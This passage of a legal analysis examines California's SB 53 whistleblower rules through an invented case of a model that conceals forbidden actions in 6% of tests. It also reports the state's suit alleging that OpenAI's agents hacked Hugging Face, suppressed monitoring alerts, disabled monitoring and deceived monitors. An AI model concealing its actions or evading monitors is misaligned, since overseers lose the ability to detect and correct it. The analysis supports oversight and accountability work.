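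The study can't establish that the reports caused the improvement. Employees may report more at firms whose managers already listen to them, and such firms would probably face fewer lawsuits anyway. The study also compares degrees of use, not firms with and without a channel, so it offers little evidence about a channel that a company creates only because the law requires one. The reports concerned matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, which usually have an identifiable victim who might sue. Customers who never learn that a model hides its actions won't sue over it. A developer could therefore save money on lawsuits by fixing harassment complaints promptly without fixing the behavior behind the 0.2% figure in its system card.

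The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays awards to people who report securities violations. Three-quarters of recipients had first tried to raise the problem internally, according to SEC figures cited in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an appeal connected with AIWI's campaign. Internal reporting evidently didn't satisfy these people, which suggests that internal channels have limits. But the figure can't show how often internal reports succeed, because an employee whose company fixed the problem would seldom have gone on to the SEC.

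AIWI adds that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. If whistleblowers in general reported internally first as often as award recipients did, those who did so would have faced about six times the retaliation risk of those who didn't. But award recipients may not be representative of whistleblowers in general. Part of the difference in risk is also unavoidable, because a company can't easily punish someone who has spoken only to the government in confidence. Anonymous internal reports are supposed to offer similar safety, but they offer little to an evaluator whose results only eight people have seen, because so few people could have made the report.

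There is even less evidence about AI companies. AIWI wants them to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how often retaliation follows. Anthropic has informally shared some information with METR about the use of its channel, but no major developer regularly publishes these figures. Without them, nobody outside a company can tell whether its anonymous process has ever led it to retest a model.

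Outside reviewers could find some of the problems the channel misses. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that independent reviewers check whether developers follow their own frameworks. They cite research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers about problems they have kept from upper management. A reviewer could ask all eight people on the alignment team the same questions, so that none of them would stand out for having agreed to talk. But Homewood and colleagues also warn that employees may censor themselves, and the evaluator would have good reason to do so if a manager sat in on the interview.

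## Reporting to the attorney general, and what the state can do

By June 30, 2027, the last date in the invented timeline, the company's directors should know about the missed reassessment and the 6% result. If they do nothing, the evaluator can report the matter outside the company. The act protects the evaluator in doing so only if the report goes to certain recipients, and those recipients are largely free to decide what to do next.

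### Who can receive a protected report

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code names two outside recipients for reports, California's attorney general and "a federal authority". Covered employees can reach the attorney general through the whistleblower hotline that the office runs under section 1102.7, an older provision that applies to workers in every industry.

SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority". The Justice Department and the SEC would presumably count, as would the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. It's less certain that a congressional committee would count, though courts must construe the act liberally, which favors including it. No federal agency has general responsibility for the safety of AI models, so the evaluator would have to connect the 6% figure to an agency's existing work. The Federal Trade Commission might be interested, for example,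 if a salesperson had quoted the old 0.2% figure to a bank.

OES is not on the list, even though it accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public. An employee who reported an incident only to OES would have to rely on section 1102.5, which doesn't cover reports of danger alone. Sending the same report to the attorney general would be safer.

The table shows where a covered employee in California has protection under SB 53 or section 1102.5.

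| Outside recipient | Report of a danger | Report of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Yes | Yes |
| A federal authority | Yes, if the body counts as one | Yes |
| OES | No | Yes, under section 1102.5 |
| Another state's attorney general | No | Probably, under section 1102.5 |
| The European Union's AI Office | No | Doubtful |
| Journalists and the public | No | No |

A newspaper could tell the model's customers about the 6% within a day, but the act doesn't protect the evaluator for talking to reporters, even if the attorney general has had the report for a year and done nothing.

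### The European rules on going public

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states have written into their own laws, protects some disclosures to the press. A person who reports to an authority may go public if the authority takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They may go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach could pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authority would lead to retaliation or have little prospect of success.

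The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects contractors and former employees, whom SB 53 leaves out or doesn't mention. Unlike SB 53, it doesn't protect reports of danger alone, because the person must be reporting a breach of the law. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so leaving a serious danger unaddressed can itself be a breach. An evaluator who has an alarming test result but no broken promise to report has to argue about potential casualties under SB 53, but could argue under the European rules that the company had failed to mitigate a known risk.

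In November 2025, the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders may take their concerns there if their own governments can't offer an expert alternative. An evaluator in San Francisco who did so would be taking a legal risk, because SB 53 doesn't list foreign authorities among those who can receive protected reports, and the laws of EU member states would be hard to enforce against a California employer over a job in California.

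### How confidential a report is

Section 1102.7 requires the attorney general, or the agency to which the office refers a hotline call, to keep the information confidential during the initial review, including the identities of the caller and the employer. LawAI says that SB 53's outside channels lack confidentiality rules, but for the hotline this is true only after the initial review. The section also refers to *calls*, so it may not cover a report that an employee mails or submits through a website.

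Even if the state kept the evaluator's name secret, its requests for evidence could still reveal who they are. If investigators demanded the results of the February 22 test, the company would know that one of the eight people who had seen them had probably talked. Requesting the results of every alignment test since the model's release would protect the evaluator better, but it would also give the company more to dispute and more time to do it.

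Ganz and Koch want the attorney general's office to adopt secure and anonymous reporting channels, strong confidentiality policies and deadlines for responding. The office could do all of this without a new law. They also cite research suggesting that companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously.

### What happens after the report arrives

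Section 1102.7 requires the attorney general to refer hotline calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. For a violation of SB 53, that authority is the attorney general's own office, since only it can seek the act's penalties. There may be no obvious agency to receive a call about a danger that breaks no rule.

SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to investigate a covered employee's report, reach a decision by any date or tell the employee what happened. It does require the company to give the employee monthly updates on an anonymous internal report. In the EU, national authorities must normally give a whistleblower feedback within three months.

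The attorney general may send covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. For example, if the evaluator had described how the model might disable protective equipment on an electricity grid, the attorney general could forward the report to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's large private utilities. The commission could then ask those utilities whether they use the model, even if the developer had broken no rule.

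Forwarding a report also creates risks for the employee who made it. Officials must first strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the act doesn't require them to consider the employee's identity. The exemption from public disclosure covers only requests under the California Public Records Act, while federal agencies answer requests under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemptions.

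In California, the exemption protects the employee and the company's secrets, but customers can't ask to see the report. The public may learn something from the attorney general's annual summaries, which begin on January 1, 2027. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires each summary to contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed since the previous summary. The office sends each summary to the Legislature and the governor.

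These summaries won't include reports that the attorney general's office has received but not reviewed, and the section doesn't require a count of reports from employees who aren't covered, such as a training engineer who reveals a violation. The attorney general must also omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, a covered employee's confidentiality, public safety or national security.

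Aggregation works poorly when there are few reports. If 40 employees reported in a year, the attorney general's office could safely state that 12 of the reports concerned models that deceived their developers. If only one employee reported, describing the report might identify that person, so the office might have to disclose little more than that it received one report.

The summary would also arrive late. If the evaluator called the hotline in July 2027 and the office published its summaries each January, the earliest summary to reflect the call would appear in January 2028, about a year after the model's release. It would probably not name the company or the model, so a customer who read it couldn't tell which system card to doubt.

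### Penalties for breaking the act

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- breaks its own framework

Only the attorney general can bring the case. A customer who relied on the 0.2% figure can't sue under these provisions, and neither can the evaluator.

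For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. It is a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google, so a single penalty would hardly change a decision about a flagship model. The total would depend on how a court counts violations, because the act has no rule for counting them. A missed reassessment might count as one violation or as a new one for each day of delay. If a company repeated a misleading figure in several system cards, the attorney general could reasonably argue that each card was a separate violation.

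SB 53 sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, so the attorney general would need another law to enforce their duties. The most likely one is California's Unfair Competition Law, which *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes as a broad protection against "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices. A practice can be unlawful under that law because it violates another statute, so a smaller developer's breach of SB 53 might qualify. The developer would argue that the Legislature deliberately limited penalties to large companies.

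The Unfair Competition Law also lets private plaintiffs who have lost money or property seek a court order, though not civil penalties. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits used it to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies mainly on incidents in which AI agents acted outside human control. If the case succeeds, people other than the attorney general will have a way to challenge unsafe conduct. The companies will probably argue that the nonprofits have not suffered the required loss.

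### When the report shows danger but no violation

An evaluator who has only the test result might persuade the attorney general that the model is dangerous without identifying any rule the company broke. SB 53 protects such a report if it meets the danger ground, but gives the state no power to act on it. The attorney general can't use the act to make the company carry out a new risk assessment, correct a system card or withdraw a model. Ganz and Koch observe that the act doesn't require developers to take any action when a risk is likely to turn into harm.

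The state would therefore have to pressure the company in some other way, most simply by asking questions. A letter from the attorney general's office about the 6% figure would create a record that management knew of it, which would make it much riskier for the company to repeat the 0.2% figure to customers. But the letter wouldn't force the company to publish the 6% figure.

The attorney general could also sue under laws that don't depend on SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unfair practices as well as unlawful ones, and California can ask a court to stop a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. If the state proved its case, a judge could order the company to change how it tests or monitors its models. But a 6% rate of concealment in a test would be weak evidence of a public nuisance without examples of harm or near misses.

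In 2025, when Attorney General Rob Bonta allowed OpenAI to restructure, the company also signed a binding agreement with the state that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. An evaluator at OpenAI could therefore suggest that the attorney general ask whether the committee had seen the 6%. The agreement does not bind other developers.

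Ganz and Koch are somewhat hopeful about OES because they believe it can specify in detail what companies' assessments must contain. If so, OES could require developers to test for concealment under realistic conditions. The enacted text seems to give OES less power. It requires OES to create a way for developers to submit summaries of their internal-use assessments, but leaves the assessments themselves to the developers.

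The Legislature could fill the gap. In August 2026, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A duty to update the transparency report when new evidence contradicts it would help most in the evaluator's case.

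### Whether the state can judge a technical finding

A report about a model's behavior is useful only if the attorney general's staff can understand it. They would have to decide whether the evaluator's realistic tests were simply harder than the published ones. They might need to rerun the tests to find out, which requires access to the model and people who know how to design such experiments.

Ganz and Koch cite a survey of employees at frontier AI companies by AIWI, the nonprofit Koch founded, in which every respondent was either "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer a whistleblower organization's survey may be more skeptical than their colleagues, but an employee who shares these doubts has little reason to risk their career by reporting to the state.

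Ganz and Koch report that the attorney general's office announced plans to recruit an AI expert. The Criterion AI, a blog, reports that Attorney General Bonta said he was "beefing up" the office's expertise with a new AI accountability program, and that the Legislature was considering a bill to require one. One expert could tell a serious report from a confused one, but would struggle to reproduce results from several companies at once.

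### The investigation of OpenAI

The attorney general's most important AI case of 2026 began with an incident that was already public. In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. At the end of that month, his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents.

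When it announced the subpoena, the California Attorney General's Office encouraged anyone with information about this "or any similar cybersecurity incidents or risks" to contact it through its website. Employees of AI companies could respond, but the announcement didn't mention SB 53 or the protection it gives them. It did list two newer laws that the office was ready to enforce, one on companion chatbots and one on toys with chatbots.

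An employee who answered this appeal would still have to meet the act's conditions. A cybersecurity risk isn't automatically a catastrophic one, and "anyone with information" includes many people whom SB 53 doesn't protect, such as contractors.

Other states also tried to help insiders. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of attorneys general called on OpenAI to protect employees from retaliation for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct. The coalition also asked the company to halt the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe. "Harmful conduct" is much broader than SB 53's danger ground, but the request gives employees no new rights.

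### The suit of November 16

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes it as the first state suit specifically over the alleged cyberattacks by the company's agents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws.

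Several allegations resemble the evaluator's complaint. The state claims that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies and continuing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the state's further allegation that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If a court accepts that public assurances about safety can be deceptive because they conflict with what the company knew, the same reasoning could apply to a system card with an outdated figure.

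The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, and its introduction doesn't mention SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* also report only these two claims. A violation of SB 53 could still be part of the unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that are unlawful under other statutes.

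The state had plausible reasons to avoid relying on SB 53. It had already decided, according to Pho, that the Hugging Face attack fell below the act's reporting threshold, so accusing OpenAI of failing to report it would have been awkward. To use the act's ban on misleading statements, the state would have had to show that OpenAI's assurances concerned catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its framework, which the Unfair Competition Law does not require.

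The choice affects the remedies. The state wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, along with any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. The complaint names two OpenAI entities, so if a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of them, the penalties would total $400,000. A court might count differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a violation. The order the state seeks could matter more than the penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would force OpenAI to put monitoring systems and secure testing environments in place. SB 53 doesn't let the attorney general demand these measures unless the company has promised them in its own framework.

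### What the complaint reveals about insider evidence

The complaint's opening pages cite insiders once, quoting current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk that accelerating AI capabilities will lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the near future. The complaint says employees have "noted" this risk, and nothing in the passage suggests that the warning came from a confidential report. The passage describes a general fear about the technology and doesn't identify a model, a test or a result.

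The more specific evidence came from OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An employee could have reported the same behavior to the state earlier, which would have raised the question of whether OpenAI had a critical safety incident to report under SB 53.

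The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that it answered the subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI may have had legal grounds for objecting to some requests.

An insider's report could make such a response harder. Investigators who don't know what tests a company has run can only ask broad questions, which the company can answer with broad documents. If the evaluator had told them that a test on February 22 found concealment in 6% of runs, they could ask for that result and every message in which management discussed it. The company would have to produce the records, dispute the demand in court or conceal evidence of a test it knew the state had already heard about. Details like these may be the most useful thing an insider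 can give the attorney general, even when they don't prove a violation.

The office apparently still needs that kind of help. When it filed the suit, it again asked "anyone with information relevant to this case" to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to target OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. He wrote that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office.

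OpenAI can point to real disclosures. On September 16, it published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean toward transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to a Reuters report carried by Mint. One fair concern about the suit is that it could discourage other developers from publishing as much, because some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. But Pusateri's statement didn't address the specific allegation that OpenAI had withheld details of incidents, and other companies having the same problem doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

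The suit came 118 days after OpenAI announced the attack on July 21, which is quick for a case of this kind. But the victim had noticed the attack, a company had admitted responsibility, and the press had covered it for months. None of this would be true of the evaluator's finding, and the attorney general's office would have to decide without public pressure that a confidential report about a test result deserved the same effort.

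### New York's appeal to AI workers

In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James issued an industry-wide alert encouraging workers who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure portal, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The alert addressed insiders more directly than California's appeals, which had come at the end of announcements about OpenAI and asked anyone to respond.

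James cited several laws her office could use. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents. New York's SHIELD Act already requires companies to protect personal data, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims over hacking. None of these laws clearly covers a finished model that conceals forbidden actions in a test. But the alert invites reports of unsafe conduct as well as illegal conduct, so a worker doesn't have to identify a violation before using the portal.

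The invitation doesn't protect workers by itself. A worker in New York would still have to meet the conditions of section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which normally include trying to tell a supervisor first. The San Francisco evaluator could also submit the 6% figure through New York's portal. SB 53 wouldn't protect them if they reported only a danger there, because the attorney general it names is California's.

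In its summary, the law firm warns companies to expect more whistleblowing because of the alert, including from contractors and former employees. It advises them to audit their internal reporting channels and train managers not to retaliate. It also suggests reviewing their own practices and fixing problems before anyone files a complaint. A developer that followed this advice might rerun the evaluator's tests itself, even if no one had filed a complaint.

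## What an insider risks by reporting, and what the law offers in return

An evaluator who reports the 6% result could lose their job, their shares in the company and their prospects in a small industry. SB 53 forbids the company from punishing them for a protected report, but the company might do so anyway, and the evaluator would then have to go to court.

### How 30 earlier whistleblowers fared

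In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined whistleblowers from 15 industries to help governments design a reporting office for AI. They drew the cases, which date from 1978 to 2020, at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the nonprofit Government Accountability Project and one from Wikipedia. For each case, they usually spent 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing, the reports and the person's motives.

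Beri and Baker gave a range where the sources were unclear. For example, 17 of the 30 people clearly suffered retaliation and three more may have, so the retaliation rate is 57% to 67%.

| Consequence | Share of the 30 whistleblowers |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to their career | 17–30% |

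At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also held a grudge. Half made their first report inside the organization, but at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. The evaluator in the invented case is following the same path. Only four people sought anonymity, and two of them were later exposed.

The sample has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It includes only well-known whistleblowers whose reports succeeded. Anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous, so the true share who seek anonymity is probably higher than 13%. The retaliation figure could be too high, because a dramatic firing helps make a case famous, or too low, because people whose employers silenced them never reach the lists. Even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The study also doesn't compare people who had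 legal protection with people who didn't, so it can't show how much a law like SB 53 would help.

Some harms of reporting don't depend on the employer's conduct. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

According to the San Francisco Public Press, AI whistleblowers who testified to Congress or signed a 2024 open letter about AI risks have continued their careers, but people who exposed misconduct at Meta faced years of unemployment. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired from its Ethical AI team, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that companies have lawyers "set up to harm you if you make the smallest move incorrectly".

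### Contracts that keep employees quiet

Section 1107.1 bars frontier developers from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Because the ban includes enforcement, it should apply to agreements employees signed before 2026. California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5, mentions rules, regulations and policies but not contracts.

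The ban leaves most confidentiality agreements in place. A company can still forbid the evaluator to give the 6% figure to a newspaper or a customer, but it can't use the agreement to stop a report to the attorney general, even if the agreement makes no exception for such reports. An evaluator who reads only the agreement might not know that.

SB 53 as enacted also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A developer that had promised a defense agency to keep certain test results secret from everyone else could argue that the ban did not cover those results.

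Some of the strongest pressure to stay silent has come from agreements tied to employees' equity. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, told the Senate hearing that departing employees lost all their equity if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Those who signed promised not to criticize the company or tell anyone about the agreement. OpenAI has since dropped the practice.

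Suppose the evaluator wants to resign, holds $2 million in vested shares and must sign a similar agreement to keep them. If the agreement bans all criticism, it would prevent a report to the attorney general, so the company would probably violate SB 53 by asking the evaluator to sign it while they still worked there. The company could comply by adding an exception for reports to the authorities, but the agreement would still stop the evaluator from warning the model's customers.

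If the company canceled the evaluator's shares because of a protected report, the evaluator could argue that this was retaliation. But the company could instead leave the evaluator out of the share sales it arranges, which are often the only chance employees of a private company have to sell.

### Does SB 53 limit what a whistleblower can recover for lost equity?

Section 1107.2 provides only that a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage or loss under the whistleblower chapter. The San Francisco Public Press misreads the section when it reports that, if a company's stock falls after a disclosure, the whistleblower can't sue to recover the decline as a "loss of property".

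The chapter mentions property loss only when it defines catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents. The clause excluding lost equity value from property loss therefore keeps a billion-dollar fall in a developer's share price from counting as a catastrophe. It doesn't limit compensation, because the chapter's rules on remedies don't refer to property. A fired evaluator could still claim the value of shares they would have received as part of their pay.

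The newspaper is right that SB 53 does not address companies' threats to take back equity. The newspaper also says the act protects salary and benefits, but the act doesn't mention those either.

### Proving that the report led to the dismissal

The invented case could lead to a dismissal claim. Suppose the evaluator calls the attorney general's hotline on July 6, 2027, about the missed reassessment and the 6% result. On August 17, the attorney general's office asks the company for the results of the February 22 test. On September 10, the company fires the evaluator, saying they missed deadlines and copied test logs to a personal account.

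The evaluator must first show that they were a covered employee and made a protected report. The July call should qualify on the violation ground, because the reassessment had been overdue since March 24. The February conversation with management is a weaker basis, because the company had not yet broken its promise and the conversation would have to meet the danger ground.

Next, the evaluator must prove that retaliation for the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The California Supreme Court explained how this works under section 1102.5 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022).

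Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG in Lowe's home improvement stores. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to colors that customers hadn't ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he wouldn't take part. PPG investigated and eventually told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later, the supervisor and his own boss recommended firing Lawson for poor performance, and PPG fired him.

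A federal trial court ruled for PPG because Lawson had not shown that the company's explanation was a pretext. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court whether he had to, and the California court said he didn't. An employer can have both a genuine and a retaliatory reason to fire someone, and the employee only has to show that the retaliatory reason contributed to the firing. The court did not decide whether Lawson should win.

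Section 1107.1 repeats the test from *Lawson* almost word for word, so courts will very probably apply it in the same way. The evaluator could therefore admit missing the deadlines and still meet this part of the test, but would need evidence that the people responsible for the dismissal knew or suspected who had called the hotline. The 24 days between the state's request and the dismissal would help, as would good performance reviews from before July or messages in which managers guessed who had talked.

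The burden then shifts to the company, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the evaluator for legitimate, independent reasons even without the report. This is a much higher standard than a preponderance of the evidence. A defense based on missed deadlines would probably fail if three colleagues had missed similar deadlines and kept their jobs.

The copied logs are more dangerous for the evaluator. SB 53 protects employees who disclose information, but it doesn't mention copying files to prepare a report. A company that fires everyone who copies confidential files could win on this point, even if its managers welcomed a reason to fire the evaluator. The evaluator's best answer would be that they copied only the records they needed for the report, which would be hard to argue if they had also copied the company's training code.

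PPG warned in *Lawson* that the lower burden on employees would send too many weak claims to trial. Justice Kruger replied that employers can still defeat a claim before trial by showing they would have made the same decision anyway, and that any complaint about the standard should go to the Legislature.

Another California provision could make the evaluator's case easier. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* describes a rebuttable presumption of retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of certain protected activity. It appears to be in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which covers conduct that section 1102.5 protects. The company fired the evaluator 66 days after the hotline call, so the presumption could apply to the report of a violation. Section 1107.1 contains no such presumption for a report of danger alone.

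The evaluator might not get a public trial. Luskin notes that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, in which employees agree in advance to take disputes to a private arbitrator. An arbitrator could still award the evaluator compensation, but the 6% figure would probably stay private, whereas a court case might put it in a public record.

### Getting the job back while the case continues

A retaliation case can take years, and by then the company may have replaced the model and the evaluator who made the report may have left the industry. Section 1107.1 therefore lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary injunction, which could order the company to reinstate them. They can apply in the county where they live, where the retaliation happened or where the company does business.

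SB 53 makes it easier than usual for an employee to get a preliminary injunction. A party seeking one normally has to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would harm it more than the order would harm the other side. Under SB 53, the court must issue appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the whistleblower section. The judge must also consider whether letting the dismissal stand would discourage other covered employees from using their rights.

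SB 53 also prevents the company from suspending the injunction by appealing. Under California's usual rule, an appeal automatically suspends an order that compels someone to act, such as an order to rehire an employee. Without this exception to the rule, the company could keep the evaluator out of the job until the appeal ended.

But the judge decides what relief is appropriate, and reinstatement might not restore the evaluator's access to evidence, because the company could assign them to another project. An injunction also can't stop the company from disciplining or firing the evaluator for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim, so the parties would probably argue about the copied logs at this stage too.

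SB 53 allows a permanent injunction if a court finds it "just and proper", but gives no examples. Luskin complains that the law doesn't explain what permanent relief would look like.

### Damages, fees and penalties

Luskin also objects that SB 53 does not specify back pay, restored benefits, or compensatory and punitive damages. She is right about the text, but other California law provides much of what is missing when an employee reports a violation. In *Lawson*, the court stated that an employee who suffers retaliation banned by section 1102.5 may sue for damages, citing section 1105 of the Labor Code.

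An employee who reports only a danger has a less certain right to damages. Section 1105, reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1105* (2023), preserves an employee's right to damages for a violation of "this chapter", meaning Chapter 5, which contains section 1102.5. The Legislature put SB 53's whistleblower rules in a new Chapter 5.1, so section 1105 does not expressly cover them.

A court would probably allow damages anyway. Section 1107.1 refers to civil actions brought under it and lets courts award attorney's fees to a plaintiff who wins one. Its remedies also add to those under other state laws. According to a law firm's alert, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026), the section gives covered employees a private right to sue, with injunctions as one form of relief among others. Still, the first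 employee to sue under the section may have to pay lawyers to argue about whether damages are available.

The evaluator could also sue under the common-law rule against firings that violate public policy, citing section 1107.1 as evidence of that policy. California courts can award damages for lost pay and emotional distress, and punitive damages for especially bad conduct. This rule would be less useful if the company demoted the evaluator or gave them a bad reference instead of firing them.

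The table compares the remedies for a covered employee.

| Remedy | After a report of danger alone | After a report of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | Probably, but section 1107.1 doesn't mention them | Yes |
| Civil penalty paid to the employee | Probably not | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Temporary injunction | Yes | Yes |
| Attorney's fees | If the employee wins and the court agrees | If the employee wins and the court agrees |
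| Protection for relatives | No | Yes |

The $10,000 penalty for retaliation comes from section 1102.5 and applies only to violations of that section, so an employee punished for reporting danger alone probably couldn't claim it. LawAI calls the penalty meager. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, it is 0.002% of a year's revenue. The penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the transparency rules doesn't apply to retaliation.

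LawAI adds that a lawsuit for damages could deter companies more than the penalty. AI developers often pay their staff very well, which makes firing them unlawfully more expensive. Suppose the evaluator earned $300,000 in salary and $500,000 in shares a year, and was out of work for 18 months. The lost pay would be $1.2 million, or 120 times the maximum penalty for one violation. That might make a company's lawyers cautious, though it is only 0.24% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

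Few people who have just lost their job can pay for years of litigation, but a lawyer may agree to work without payment up front if the company might have to pay the bill. The court decides whether to award attorney's fees, and only a plaintiff who wins can receive them.

Section 1102.5 also offers protections that SB 53 doesn't. LawAI points out that SB 53 leaves out family members, which could discourage employees from reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. Section 1102.5, which FindLaw reproduces, forbids retaliation against relatives of a person who reported a violation. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, such as an evaluator who refuses to help write a misleading system card. And it forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for a protected report made in an earlier job, although it doesn't clearly stop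 a company from refusing to hire that person.

### When a report contains trade secrets

A useful report might reveal how the company designs its tests, which the company could call a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade-secret claims under federal and state law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The disclosure must be made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

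The evaluator's report about the missed reassessment fits this description, but a report made only on the danger ground does not, because the evaluator doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. SB 53 has no trade-secret immunity of its own that would cover such a report.

If the company sued over such a report, the evaluator could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, which SB 53 forbids, and that should be a good defense to a claim under California law. But a state statute can't override a federal one, so the company might still sue under federal trade-secret law. It would have to persuade a judge that the evaluator misused a secret by giving it confidentially to the state attorney general, in a report that state law protects. The company might well lose, but the threat of a federal lawsuit could be enough to deter an employee from reporting.

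An evaluator who also suspects a violation is in a stronger position. The federal immunity requires only a suspected violation, which doesn't have to be of SB 53. For example, the evaluator might suspect that salespeople are deceiving customers with the old 0.2% figure. The company could object that a report combining this suspicion with a warning of danger is not *solely* about a violation. The evaluator would answer that the danger explains why the deception matters.

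Section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secret information. Section 1107.1 has no such exception, but it protects only covered employees. A training engineer who isn't covered might therefore lose protection against dismissal by attaching the test design to a report of a violation. The federal immunity would protect the engineer from a trade-secret lawsuit but not from dismissal. The engineer could leave out the design, but the attorney general's staff would then have less information for judging whether the 6% result was sound.

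### Whether the state should pay whistleblowers

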